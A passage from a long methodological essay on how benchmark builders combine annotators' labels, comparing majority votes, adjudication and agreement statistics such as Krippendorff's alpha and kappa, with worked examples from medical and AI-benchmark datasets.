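AniMINT's crowd workers labelled only ten clips each, far too few to estimate any worker's error rates, even if researchers first sorted the free-text replies into categories. The experts labelled many more, but there would still be little data for estimating a separate error rate for every pair of purposes, since only 14 clips have the final label Aesthetic. If two of three annotators share a bias, their agreement also makes them look accurate and makes the third, who may be right, look careless.

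This method can give a category a high probability even when annotators disagree, because it assumes that every item has one true category and treats any other answer as an error. Suppose ten annotators, each right 80 per cent of the time, split six to four over two equally common categories. Each vote multiplies the odds of its category by four, so a lead of two votes gives odds of 16 to one, or a probability of 94 per cent. If 50 annotators split 30 to 20, the proportions are the same, but the odds are more than a million to one.

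In one case from Passonneau and Carpenter's data, the categories themselves were doubtful. For the verb "meet", trained annotators often chose the sense "fill or meet a want or need", while crowd workers favoured "satisfy a condition or restriction". The next version of the dictionary dropped the sense that crowd workers favoured. Better estimates of each person's accuracy could not have settled whether the two senses were distinct.

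The method suits questions of fact, such as whether an ImageNet photograph contains a bus. For questions about how people interpret an animation, it has the same fault as majority voting, and it also produces a probability that readers could easily mistake for the share of people who agreed.

### Whose readings a vote removes

A person who differs consistently from the rest of a small group will be outvoted repeatedly. Bazaid and Zubiaga's study of sexism labels in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic is useful evidence of this because the same three people labelled every comment in a given dialect. All nine annotators were native speakers of the dialect they labelled. Since the study concerns social judgements about text, its figures don't carry over to images.

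Carelessness explains little of the disagreement. The annotators were right on 95 to 100 per cent of hidden test comments with clear answers. When annotators saw a comment again in a later batch, they changed their label about 7 per cent of the time, whereas two different annotators disagreed on about 23 per cent of comments. This gap suggests that each annotator applied a fairly consistent standard, but that the standards differed between annotators.

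The Moroccan annotators each called between 33 and 55 per cent of comments sexist. On the comments set aside for testing models, two of them called 53 to 54 per cent sexist and the third 35 per cent. Two annotators with similar standards can decide most of the majority labels. GPT-5.6 Terra, a commercial language model, agreed with the first two on 83 to 85 per cent of comments and with the third on 73 per cent. A model that labels comments much as those two annotators do will tend to score well against the majority label, whether or not a larger group of Moroccans would have agreed with them.

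Bazaid and Zubiaga also sorted 245 of the models' errors by the kind of comment involved. In 19 of them, the comment made a derogatory generalisation about women but the vote had labelled it "not sexist". One annotator had also called the comment sexist in 14 of those 19, so the model was marked wrong for giving the same answer as that annotator. In other errors, the model's answer matched no annotator's. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged 35 comments that gave religious or modesty advice, and all three annotators had called 23 of them not sexist. One person did the sorting, and it covered only errors, so these counts don't show how often a vote removes a minority reading.

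Each group had two men and one woman, so a label that only the woman chose could never become the majority label. One response is to train a model to predict each annotator's label separately, as Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran proposed in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022). Bazaid and Zubiaga tried this with two Arabic language models and found no clear difference in how well the results matched the majority labels, so these models could learn from the outvoted labels without doing noticeably worse on that measure.

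Hiring more annotators does not protect a minority reading if researchers still take a majority vote. Suppose 20 per cent of potential annotators think red in a stock-chart clip means a rise, and the rest think it means a fall. The majority label will be "rise" about 10 per cent of the time with three randomly chosen annotators, and about 1 per cent of the time with eleven. The larger group gives a better estimate of how many people hold each reading, but only if the researchers publish the count.

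## What adjudication settles

An outvoted annotator may have noticed something the others missed. A vote gives them no chance to point it out, but adjudication sometimes does. Researchers use the word "adjudication" for three procedures, which answer different questions.

| Procedure | What happens | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion until consensus | Annotators label alone, then talk through the items on which they differed | Which label do these people accept after hearing each other's reasons? |
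| Senior expert's ruling | A more experienced person reviews the disputed item and decides | Which label does this expert think is right? |
| Tie-break | A third annotator labels the items on which the first two differed | Which label do two people out of three choose? |

A tie-break is a majority vote in stages, in which a third annotator labels only the items the first two disagree on. If there are only two options and the third annotator doesn't see the earlier answers, the result is the same as if all three had labelled every item, but it costs less. When the first two disagree on 200 of 1,000 items, the researchers pay for 2,200 labels instead of 3,000. The annotators don't explain their answers, so the final label has the same weaknesses as any other majority vote of three. With more than two options, the third annotator may pick a label that neither of the others gave, leaving the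 item without a majority.

A ruling rests on one person's judgement, which is sensible if that person knows more than the annotators. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two annotators answered questions about patients' medical records, and a senior haematologist decided the answer when they differed or when only one gave a non-answer. The haematologist could therefore replace one annotator's "can't tell" with an answer, which is reasonable when the information may be somewhere in a long record. If both annotators gave non-answers, the researchers excluded the question without asking the haematologist, so the reference answers can't be used to test whether a model would invent an answer to such a question.

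### Grading photographs of the eye

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared a vote with a discussion among the same people. Three retina specialists used a five-step scale to grade photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. They first worked alone, then discussed every image they had graded differently until they agreed. The table covers the 1,813 images that were clear enough to grade.

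| Final grade after discussion | Images | Vote gave the same grade | Vote was lower | Vote was higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,478 | 1,469 | 0 | 9 |
| Mild | 125 | 62 | 58 | 5 |
| Moderate | 144 | 118 | 25 | 1 |
| Severe | 50 | 36 | 13 | 1 |
| Proliferative | 16 | 15 | 1 | 0 |

The final grade differed from the vote for 113 images, about 6 per cent of the total, and was higher for 97 of them. Of the 210 images with a final grade of moderate or worse, the vote had missed 25, or 11.9 per cent. Individual specialists had missed between 18 and 26 per cent.

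Most of the changes probably began as two-to-one splits. The vote had been "none" for 80 of the 113 images, which normally takes two of the three grades, and the specialists discussed only images on which they had differed. So one specialist had apparently seen signs of disease that the other two had missed or dismissed. This is plausible because the first signs are microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that people can overlook but usually check once someone points them out.

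Three other ophthalmologists graded the same images without discussing them. Their majority grade differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 images, and a retina specialist looked for the cause of each difference. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36 per cent of the differences, and artefacts such as dust on the lens for 20 per cent.

Discussion also exposed unclear definitions. Some of the specialists had been counting fatty deposits as a sign of swelling if they lay within two disc diameters of the centre of vision, while the protocol said one. A vote would have recorded whichever distance two of the three used. After noticing this, the specialists reassessed every image it might affect. They also agreed on a more precise boundary between moderate and severe disease, which resolved many of their other disagreements.

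The choice of reference changed how much a technical improvement seemed to help. Krause and colleagues measured their models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a healthy one. When they gave the model sharper images, its AUC for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus, but by only about 0.01 against the vote. Many of the mild cases counted as healthy under the vote, so learning to spot them did little to raise the model's AUC.

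These results don't prove the consensus was right. Krause and colleagues compared the vote with a consensus among the same three people, so the 11.9 per cent measures how often discussion changed the result, not how often the vote was wrong. The causes they found suggest that most changes were improvements. But a second panel might have drawn the boundaries elsewhere, and the researchers recommend comparing different panels.

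### Disagreements that discussion leaves open

A disagreement is resolvable if the people involved would agree after exchanging reasons and evidence. *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) measured how many disagreements experts resolved. Thirty-six sleep technologists read overnight recordings of brain waves and other signals. Working in panels of three, they assigned each 30-second segment to one of five sleep stages and disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 segments.

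The three technologists then took turns reviewing the disputed segments. Each saw the others' current labels and any reasons given so far, chose a label again, cited at least one rule from the scoring guidelines, and recorded how far the segment met the rule's conditions. After each had taken a turn, 1,667 segments, or 37 per cent of those in dispute, were still unresolved.

Because the technologists had recorded their reasons, the researchers could analyse why they still disagreed. Disagreement over whether a particular feature was present, above all slow brain waves, was a better predictor of unresolved segments than differences in experience or screen setup. Whoever maintains the guidelines can use a list of such features to decide which definitions to work on.

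The 37 per cent probably includes some disagreements that could have been resolved, because the first person to review a segment never had a chance to answer the reasons the other two gave later. The eye specialists, by contrast, had to continue until they agreed, so we can't tell from their final grades whether all three were persuaded or one of them gave up.

Some disagreements persist because the image doesn't contain the answer. If three dermatologists discuss a photograph of a rash and agree on eczema, their agreement adds no information to the photograph. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil et al., 2023) separates this inherent uncertainty from uncertainty caused by unreliable annotation. The study used photographs of skin conditions for which several dermatologists each listed possible diagnoses. Much of the dataset was significantly uncertain, and reducing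 the lists to one label per case overstated the models' performance.

### Persuasion and conformity

People may also agree for poor reasons. Before their main study, Schaekermann and colleagues watched three technologists discuss cases in person. The conversation sometimes favoured the most dominant person or the one who seemed most expert, and jokes about each other's grading style distracted the group. A video call had similar problems, so the researchers moved the discussion to written comments under pseudonyms. In radiology, *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* likewise mentions bias from vocal leaders and from people seeking to confirm what they already think.

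An experiment with crowd workers suggests that careful design can limit the problem. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) asked workers to decide whether product reviews were sarcastic and whether sentences stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Small groups discussed disputed items under pseudonyms. Each worker then gave a final answer without seeing the others' and could choose "irresolvable". Groups that began split two to one ended with the original majority's label only about half the time. Otherwise, the dissenter won the others over or the group failed to agree.

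The discussion also made workers more accurate on 25 sentences with known answers. Telling workers that others had disagreed, without letting them talk, had no detectable effect, although only 26 people took part in that version of the experiment. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the reasons people gave rather than from pressure to fit in.

Even a well-run discussion changes what the label records, because the annotators learn things that an ordinary viewer doesn't know. The eye specialists said they had been more precise than doctors usually are in everyday practice, which is an advantage when the target is a disease. But suppose ten people discuss the shaking password box, and someone explains the convention to the three who didn't understand it. All ten would then write "wrong password", while three in ten new users would still be confused. The consensus would be a good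 label for what the designer intended, but it would misrepresent how people interpret the animation.

### Which AniMINT clips needed discussion

AniMINT's experts discussed only the clips for which all three had chosen different purposes. Liang and colleagues don't report how many such clips there were. Suppose all three experts agreed on 230 of the 300 clips, two agreed on 60, and all differed on ten. These invented figures would give roughly the reported Krippendorff's alpha. The experts would then have discussed ten of the 70 disputed clips, and a majority vote would have decided the other 60.

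Two-to-one splits may benefit more from discussion than three-way splits. A vote leaves a three-way split without a label, which makes it a convenient case to discuss, but a vote can give a two-to-one split the wrong label. In one AniMINT clip, an Android phone appears to move from the home screen to the list of apps. The written context explains that the user has repeatedly tried to swipe up and failed, so the phone is showing the correct gesture. The reference label is Demonstration, but eight of the nine models chose Transition. If two experts had also overlooked the context, a vote would have made Transition the reference label, whereas in a discussion the third expert could have corrected the mistake in a sentence.

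A three-way split is more likely to mean that the clip is obscure or that the categories overlap. For example, a ripple that pulses around a menu button draws attention to the button, which makes it a Highlight, but presumably the designer wants the user to press it, which makes it Guidance. The experts might agree to use Guidance only if the animation shows what gesture to make. That would be a useful rule, but they would have invented it, and they would need to apply it to clips they had already labelled, including those on which they had all agreed. Liang and colleagues do not describe such a second pass.

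Discussion is therefore most valuable for two-to-one splits over something people can check, such as an overlooked movement or a line of context. The crowd-work experiment can't confirm this, because its tasks had only two options and so couldn't produce a three-way split. In that experiment, groups split two to one reached agreement less often than pairs who disagreed, so some of AniMINT's 60 clips would probably have stayed unresolved even after discussion. At two minutes a clip, discussing all 60 would have taken three experts a total of six hours and cost only 120 dollars at AniMINT's rate of pay.

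### Keeping the labels from before and after

A final label doesn't show whether annotators agreed immediately, outvoted someone or had a long discussion. Researchers can keep this information by storing each annotator's original label, the final label and how the group reached it.

In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) studied whether video models register that they have seen enough evidence to answer a question. Three raters looked at 900 screens showing the frames a model had received and answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Before adjudication, agreement between the two primary raters was 0.717 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Calculating agreement after adjudication would make little sense, because adjudication is meant to remove the differences.

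*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compares models with individual dermatologists, whose diagnoses had to be reconstructed from the public data. It uses 78 of 318 suitable cases. These cases had more diagnoses each than the 240 excluded, and dermatologists were less confident about them, so the comparison covers an unusually uncertain set of cases.

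Keeping both individual and adjudicated labels allows tests that neither would support alone. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018) used eye images with many individual grades and one grade from a panel discussion. It could therefore check whether a model flagged the patients who most need a second opinion, those for whom the individual doctors' combined grade differed from the panel's.

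Annotators' reasons are worth storing too. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, gives examples in which a fact checker and a medical expert each explained their judgement. In one example, an expert changed a verdict after reading the comments. In another, the two still disagreed. In a third, both found an error, but the expert added a qualification that a yes-or-no label couldn't record. New annotators can also learn from stored discussions. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020) reports a test with ten non-specialist eye-care professionals. Reading the experts' discussions helped them understand the correct diagnosis better than feedback on their own mistakes did.

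### Dropping unresolved items

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents recognise the risks of an action before they take it. Three AI judges, which the researchers had checked against human labels, voted on each response. If the judges reached no majority, the researchers left the response out of the main results.

There is a good argument for doing the same with items that human annotators can't settle. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the reference answers are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone labelling at random. If two labels are equally defensible and the answer key contains only one, a model that gives the other loses a point without having made a mistake.

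Dropping disputed items leaves an unrepresentative sample. Krause and colleagues found that graders disagreed more often about images that turned out to show disease serious enough for a referral. Dropping every disputed image before the discussion would have removed a disproportionate share of the diseased eyes. Dropping only the images that remain unresolved afterwards biases the sample less, because it keeps those in which graders had at first overlooked microaneurysms.

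Dropping unresolved clips affects small categories most. Only 14 AniMINT clips have the final label Aesthetic, so each counts for about 7 percentage points of a model's score on that category. Dropping five of them as unresolved would raise that to about 11 points and remove some of the clips that best test whether a model notices a second reading. Putting the unresolved clips in a separate set, with all the defensible labels attached, would keep that test without marking a model wrong for a reasonable answer.

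## How Krippendorff's alpha is calculated

The simplest agreement statistic is raw agreement, the share of answer pairs that match. It is hard to interpret alone because annotators who guess also match some of the time. For example, two annotators who toss coins to choose between "loading" and "error" will agree on about half the clips.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that chance would produce:

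alpha = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ, the observed disagreement, is the average distance between two answers to the same item. Dₑ, the expected disagreement, is the average distance between two answers drawn at random from the whole dataset, regardless of item. For unordered labels, the distance is 0 if two answers match and 1 if they don't, so Dₒ and Dₑ are the proportions of pairs that don't match.

Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect, because Dₒ is then zero, and 0 when agreement is at chance level, because Dₒ then equals Dₑ. It is negative when two answers to the same clip differ more often than two answers drawn at random. The alpha of 0.78 for AniMINT's purpose labels means the experts' disagreement was 22 per cent of the level expected by chance.

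### The table of paired answers

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, arranges the calculation in a table called a coincidence matrix, with one row and one column for each label:

1. For each item, list every ordered pair of answers from different annotators. Three answers make six ordered pairs, because each of the three possible pairs appears in both directions.
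2. Give each pair a weight of 1/(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of answers to that item.
3. Add the weight to the cell for that pair of labels. Matching pairs go on the diagonal and mismatched pairs go off it.
4. For Dₒ, multiply each cell by the distance between its two labels, add up the results, and divide by *n*, the total of all the cells.
5. For Dₑ, do the same with the number of ways of drawing each pair of labels from all *n* answers, and divide by *n*(*n* − 1).

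The weights make each answer count once. A clip with ten answers has 90 ordered pairs and a clip with three has six, so without weights the first clip would count fifteen times as much as the second. With the weights, the first clip contributes ten to the total and the second contributes three.

Missing answers need no special step, since *m* can vary from item to item. But an item with only one answer has no pairs, so it drops out of the calculation.

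### Five clips and three annotators

Suppose three annotators mark each of five clips as loading (A), an error (B), or "I don't know" (?). The researchers can count "?" as a third label or treat it as a missing answer. For each clip and rule, the table shows the weight of the mismatched pairs out of the clip's total weight.

| Clip | Answers | "?" as a label | "?" as missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A, A | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
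| 2 | B, B, B | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 3 | A, A, ? | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| 4 | B, ?, ? | 2 of 3 | Dropped |
| 5 | A, B, ? | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | | 7 of 15 | 2 of 10 |

With "?" as a label, the coincidence matrix is:

| | A | B | ? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 5 |
| ? | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |

The cells off the diagonal add up to 7, so Dₒ is 7/15, or 0.467. Dₑ is the probability that two of the 15 answers, drawn at random without replacement, differ. There are 15 × 14 = 210 ordered ways to draw two answers, and the answers differ in 2 × (6 × 5 + 6 × 4 + 5 × 4) = 148 of them. Dₑ is therefore 148/210, or 0.705, and alpha is 1 − 0.467/0.705, or about 0.34.

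If "?" counts as missing, clip 4 has only one answer left and drops out of the calculation. The other clips have ten answers in total, six A and four B. Dₒ is 2/10 and Dₑ is (2 × 6 × 4)/(10 × 9) = 48/90, so alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.533, or about 0.63.

Treating "?" as missing nearly doubles alpha, although nobody changed an answer, because it makes clip 3 unanimous and removes clip 4, which two of the three annotators couldn't interpret. A stricter rule that discards every clip with a non-answer would leave only the first two clips and an alpha of 1.

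Counting non-answers as a label can also raise alpha. If the answers had been AAA, BBB, AB?, ??? and ???, alpha would be 0.71 with "?" counted as a label and 0.56 with it treated as missing. The first figure is higher because the annotators mostly agree about which clips they can't interpret.

A separate alpha for whether people answered would reveal this difference. Replacing A and B with "answered" gives an alpha of 0.05 for the first set of clips and 0.75 for the second. In the first set, knowing that one annotator said "I don't know" about a clip barely helps predict whether the others did. Liang and colleagues' argument for keeping "I don't know" replies requires that these replies depend on the clip. The same calculation on AniMINT's crowd replies would test whether they do.

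Some answers are missing because nobody asked for them. In *RealityBench*, an October 2026 benchmark that tests whether VLMs can document physical work, some raters judged only some of the photographs. Perrault, Takiar and colleagues (2026) used alpha partly because it allows for such gaps. An annotator who looks at a clip and writes "I don't know" leaves a different kind of gap, but the formula treats both the same way.

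A non-answer may even be correct. *IMPACTeen* (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz et al., 2026) collected judgements of 1,021 short texts in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Annotators said whether the teenager gave in or chose "hard to assess", and the researchers left out the "hard to assess" answers when they measured agreement. Yet they had deliberately generated some texts with unclear outcomes. In a published example about a boy's ripped jeans, a teenage annotator and a communication expert both chose "hard to assess" for the outcome, so leaving these answers out discards a case where annotators agreed. A reported alpha is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say how they treated non-answers.

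### Ordered labels

Some mismatches are worse than others. If annotators use a five-point scale to rate how far an air mattress has deflated, a 2 and a 3 are closer than a 1 and a 5. The distance for unordered labels would treat both pairs as equally bad.

For ranked labels, Krippendorff's distance depends on how many answers lie between two ranks. It adds half the answers at each of the two ranks to all the answers at the ranks between them, then squares the total. In one of Krippendorff's examples, observers used the first three ranks 9, 13 and 10 times. The distance from the first rank to the second is (4.5 + 6.5)², or 121, and from the first to the third is (4.5 + 13 + 5)², or about 506. Confusing the first rank with the third counts about four times as much as confusing it with the second.

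That example has four observers and twelve items, with 40 answers that can form pairs. Alpha is 0.743 if the answers are treated as unordered labels, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as measurements on an evenly spaced scale. The last two figures are higher because many disagreements were between neighbouring values. Researchers should choose the distance that suits the question, not the one that gives the highest alpha.

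*Graph2Counsel* (2026) uses the version of alpha for ranks because its expert evaluators ranked counselling dialogues. Two evaluators who rank the same dialogue first and second disagree less than two who rank it first and last. AniMINT's seven purposes have no order, so the distance for unordered labels suits them. "I don't know" has no place on an ordered scale, so researchers who use ranks must treat it as missing, analyse it separately, or invent a distance between it and every rank.

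### Cohen's and Fleiss's kappa

Two older statistics, Cohen's kappa and Fleiss's kappa, also correct for chance, using the formula (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). Cohen's kappa is for two annotators and estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator used each label. Fleiss's kappa allows more annotators but needs the same number of answers for every item, and it estimates chance agreement from everyone's labels together. Alpha also pools the labels, but it accepts varying numbers of answers per item and any suitable measure of distance between labels.

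Another of Krippendorff's examples shows how the estimates differ. Meg and Owen each sort ten items into categories 0 and 1, and they agree on six. Meg puts two items in category 1 and Owen puts four.

| Statistic | Chance agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.560 | 0.091 |
| Fleiss's kappa | 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.580 | 0.048 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − (2 × 14 × 6)/(20 × 19) = 0.558 | 0.095 |

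Alpha differs from Fleiss's kappa here only because it draws the two random answers without replacement. The difference shrinks as the dataset grows, and would be less than 0.001 for AniMINT's 900 expert labels.

### When one label dominates

All three statistics can be low even when annotators nearly always agree. Suppose two annotators check 100 clips for errors and give the same answer for 90 of them.

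| Both say "error" | Both say "no error" | They differ | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 85 | 10 | 90% | 0.45 |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 |

In the last row, 95 per cent of all the labels are "no error", so two labels drawn at random would nearly always match. The annotators never agreed on an error, and their observed agreement is no better than chance.

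The same effect appears in RealityBench, where six raters judged whether each computer-rendered photograph of a solar installation or vehicle was adequate proof of the work. The raters agreed in 90 per cent of comparisons for close-ups of equipment labels and 78 per cent for photographs of wiring, but alpha was almost the same, at 0.58 and 0.56.

Verdicts were probably much more lopsided for the equipment labels than for the wiring. The benchmark's automatic scorer accepted only 6 per cent of random photographs of equipment labels, compared with 39 per cent for wiring. The raters' agreement and alpha imply an expected disagreement of roughly 0.24 for the equipment labels and 0.50 for the wiring. Each extra percentage point of observed disagreement therefore lowered alpha by about 0.04 for the labels and 0.02 for the wiring.

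For the same reason, a small difference in raw agreement can produce a large difference in alpha. For a circuit-breaker directory, another lopsided set, the raters agreed in 94 per cent of comparisons and alpha was 0.79. Raw agreement was only four points higher than for the equipment labels, but alpha was 0.21 higher. Each set had only about 30 photographs, so a few changed verdicts could have removed much of the gap.

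Alpha can rank two sets in the opposite order to raw agreement. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers whether AI-written answers to questions about images were correct. On one set of 540 questions, the reviewers agreed 98.5 per cent of the time and alpha was 0.85. On another, they agreed 98.1 per cent of the time and alpha was 0.91. Expected disagreement must have been about twice as high in the second set, because its verdicts were more evenly split.

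Singla and colleagues report that reviewers corrected 42.8 per cent of the answers in the hardest set. If a similar share of the individual verdicts had been "incorrect", the formula would give an alpha of about 0.97 for the reported raw agreement of 98.3 per cent, but the paper reports 0.86. Either the corrections and the verdicts came from different counts, or one of the figures is wrong.

Whether a low alpha on lopsided data is a fault depends on what the researcher wants to know. Alpha keeps an annotator who rejects every photograph without looking from appearing reliable when most photographs deserve rejection. But careful annotators can also get a low alpha if the dataset has too few examples of the rare label to show that they recognise it.

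*Graph2Counsel* reports the percentage of sessions on which evaluators agreed about safety instead of alpha, because unsafe sessions were rare and made alpha unreliable. That percentage would also be high if the evaluators had never looked for unsafe content. *But what is your honest answer?* (2025) reports alphas near zero for several single-choice questions and attributes them largely to a skewed distribution of labels. That explanation holds only if raw agreement was high, so readers need both alpha and raw agreement.

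It also helps to report agreement on the rare label alone. In the first row of the invented error example, both annotators said "error" for 45 of the 55 clips that at least one of them had flagged. The figures were 5 of 15 in the second row and none of 10 in the third. Researchers could also include more clips with errors in the agreement test, but alpha would then describe that sample rather than the benchmark.

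### Choosing what counts as chance

Alpha and both kappas estimate chance agreement from the labels, but researchers can also fix it in advance. VPAC-Bench (September 2026) tests whether VLMs can tell which stage of an activity a photograph shows, such as before or after a tool touches an object. In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected two sets of labels for 120 examples and found 86 per cent agreement, averaged over several kinds of label. They set chance agreement at 0.50, which gives a kappa of (0.86 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.72.

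They call this Cohen's kappa, although Cohen's formula would have estimated chance from the annotators' own labels. Their reason for using 0.50 is that each photograph lies near a boundary between two stages, so an annotator who guessed would be choosing between two options. The same 86 per cent could have produced very different values:

| Assumption about the labels | Chance agreement | Kappa |
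|---|---|---|
| Seven equally common labels | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Two equally common labels | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Two labels, split 80 to 20 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Two labels, split 90 to 10 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

A fixed value is defensible for a pair of stages that the researchers have balanced, and it doesn't penalise annotators when one label is common. But the 86 per cent also covers other kinds of label, some with more than two options, and the argument for 0.50 doesn't apply to them. Dai and colleagues say they report kappa because a skewed distribution inflates raw agreement, as it does for those labels. With chance agreement fixed at 0.50, however, kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it can't correct for the skew.

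### Free-text answers

Researchers can't put free text directly into the formula for unordered labels. Suppose no two workers' answers about AniMINT's clips have the same wording, so that "loading", "it's loading" and "the app is starting up" count as separate labels. Every pair of answers then mismatches, so Dₒ and Dₑ are both 1 and alpha is 0, even if the workers agree completely about what each clip means.

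One solution is to calculate alpha on something simpler than the text. Singla and colleagues had reviewers type corrections to wrong answers, but calculated alpha only on the verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect". Two reviewers who both rejected an answer therefore count as agreeing, even if they wrote different corrections. Researchers could also group free-text answers by meaning, though alpha, like a vote, would then depend on the grouping.

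A similar simplification works for boxes drawn on images. In *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations With Krippendorff's Alpha*, Nassar, Pavon-Harr and colleagues (2019) treated each pixel as an item that an annotator had placed inside or outside a box. Two boxes that overlap almost completely then count as a small disagreement rather than a total mismatch.

The alternative is to keep the text and measure how far apart two answers are. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022) tested this approach on seven kinds of annotation, including translations, ranked lists and boxes on images. One of its distances for translations was based on GLEU, which scores how much the wording of two texts overlaps. Dₒ is the average distance between translations of the same sentence, and Dₑ is the average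 distance between translations of different sentences, which stand in for random answers.

The distance must make sense for answers to different items, or the researchers can't calculate Dₑ. It should also be the same in both directions and zero only for identical answers. Later work has extended the method to other kinds of answer. *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), for example, defines distances between graphs that annotators drew to represent a narrative.

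Braylan and colleagues found alpha hard to interpret for such data. Suppose two replies about the same clip are on average 0.6 apart and two replies about different clips are 0.95 apart. Alpha is then 1 − 0.6/0.95, or 0.37, which looks poor. But because people word the same idea in many ways, alpha could be this low even if every pair of replies about the same clip were closer than any pair about different clips. A different distance measure could give a much higher alpha for the same replies, so no single cut-off for acceptable agreement works for all tasks.

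They propose two other measures, which compare the whole range of distances instead of the averages. One uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It helps researchers choose a distance function that separates real answers from random ones. The other, called sigma, gives a minimum for the share of distances between answers to the same item that are significantly smaller than chance. In the example with an alpha of 0.37, sigma should be close to 1 if the two ranges don't overlap. In their tests, these measures gave more consistent results than alpha across tasks and distance functions.

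A distance based on wording can still be a poor measure of difference in meaning. "The login failed" and "the login worked" are opposites but share most of their words, while "the login failed" and "wrong password" could describe the same event but share none. Szczęsny and colleagues instead compared their annotators' free-text answers by the cosine similarity of embeddings, which are lists of numbers a model produces to represent a text's meaning. This should place more paraphrases close together, but may also do so for opposite statements about the same subject.

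Comparing replies across different clips can also make agreement look better than it is. Suppose one worker thinks a shaking password box means "rejected" and another thinks the app is still checking. Their replies both mention a password, so they will be closer to each other than to a reply about a filling bottle. Alpha could be high even though the workers disagree about what the shaking means, which is all the researchers wanted to know. A stricter test would estimate the disagreement expected by chance from replies to other clips of password boxes.

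Non-answers also cause trouble when the distance between answers is based on wording. Two workers who both write "I don't know" count as agreeing perfectly, as they do when it is an ordinary label. If one writes "no idea" instead, the two non-answers count as completely different.

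## Reading alpha when the target is human interpretation

Liang and colleagues describe the AniMINT experts' alpha of 0.78 as substantial and reliable agreement. Under the best-known rule for reading alpha, that value supports only tentative conclusions, because the rule sets 0.80 as the minimum for accepting data and 0.667 as the minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. The rule comes from a field where disagreement counts as a fault in the data, so it can mislead when a benchmark is meant to record how people interpret what they see.

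### Where 0.667 and 0.80 come from

Alpha comes from content analysis, in which people code texts or images to produce data for researchers. For instance, they might code the tone of newspaper articles so that researchers can test a claim about the press. Krippendorff presents alpha as a way to judge how far researchers can trust such data to represent something worth analysing.

Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), trace the 0.80 threshold to a comment in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook that correlations between two coded variables tended to be insignificant when the codes' reliability was below 0.8. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether newspapers that support an incumbent describe the challenger as a sure loser. If the coders often misjudge the tone at random, their mistakes weaken the measured correlation, and the researcher may miss the relationship.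 The threshold began as a rule of thumb for this kind of analysis. In 1996 Carletta applied it to kappa-like statistics in computational linguistics, where many researchers came to treat 0.8 as a guarantee of quality.

Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes a 2004 edition of the textbook, which calls the lower figure, 0.667, "the lowest conceivable limit" where tentative conclusions are acceptable. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of a manual for text-analysis software, lists Krippendorff's 2019 recommendations, the first of which is to aim for an alpha of 1, so neither number was a target. The word "substantial" fits a different scale, which Landis and Koch proposed for kappa in 1977, where it describes values from 0.61 to 0.80.

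An alpha close to a threshold also needs a margin of error. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) give an example in which five people rated coverage of a challenger in 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale, from "sure loser" to "likely winner". Alpha was 0.76. To see how much alpha could vary by chance, Hayes and Krippendorff drew pairs of ratings at random from the data 10,000 times and recalculated it each time. The middle 95 per cent of the results ran from 0.71 to 0.81. They estimated a probability of about 1 per cent that the true alpha was below 0.70, and about 95 per cent that it was below 0.80.

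The same ratings can also pass or fail a threshold depending on how alpha is calculated. Hayes and Krippendorff got an alpha of 0.76 when they treated the four points of the rating scale as ranks, but only 0.48 when they treated them as unordered labels. Reidsma and Carletta cite Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey of agreement statistics for the general point that different methods give different values, which makes the values hard to compare with a threshold. Reidsma and Carletta themselves reject a single threshold because one number can't show what form the disagreement takes.

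### Two readings of a low alpha

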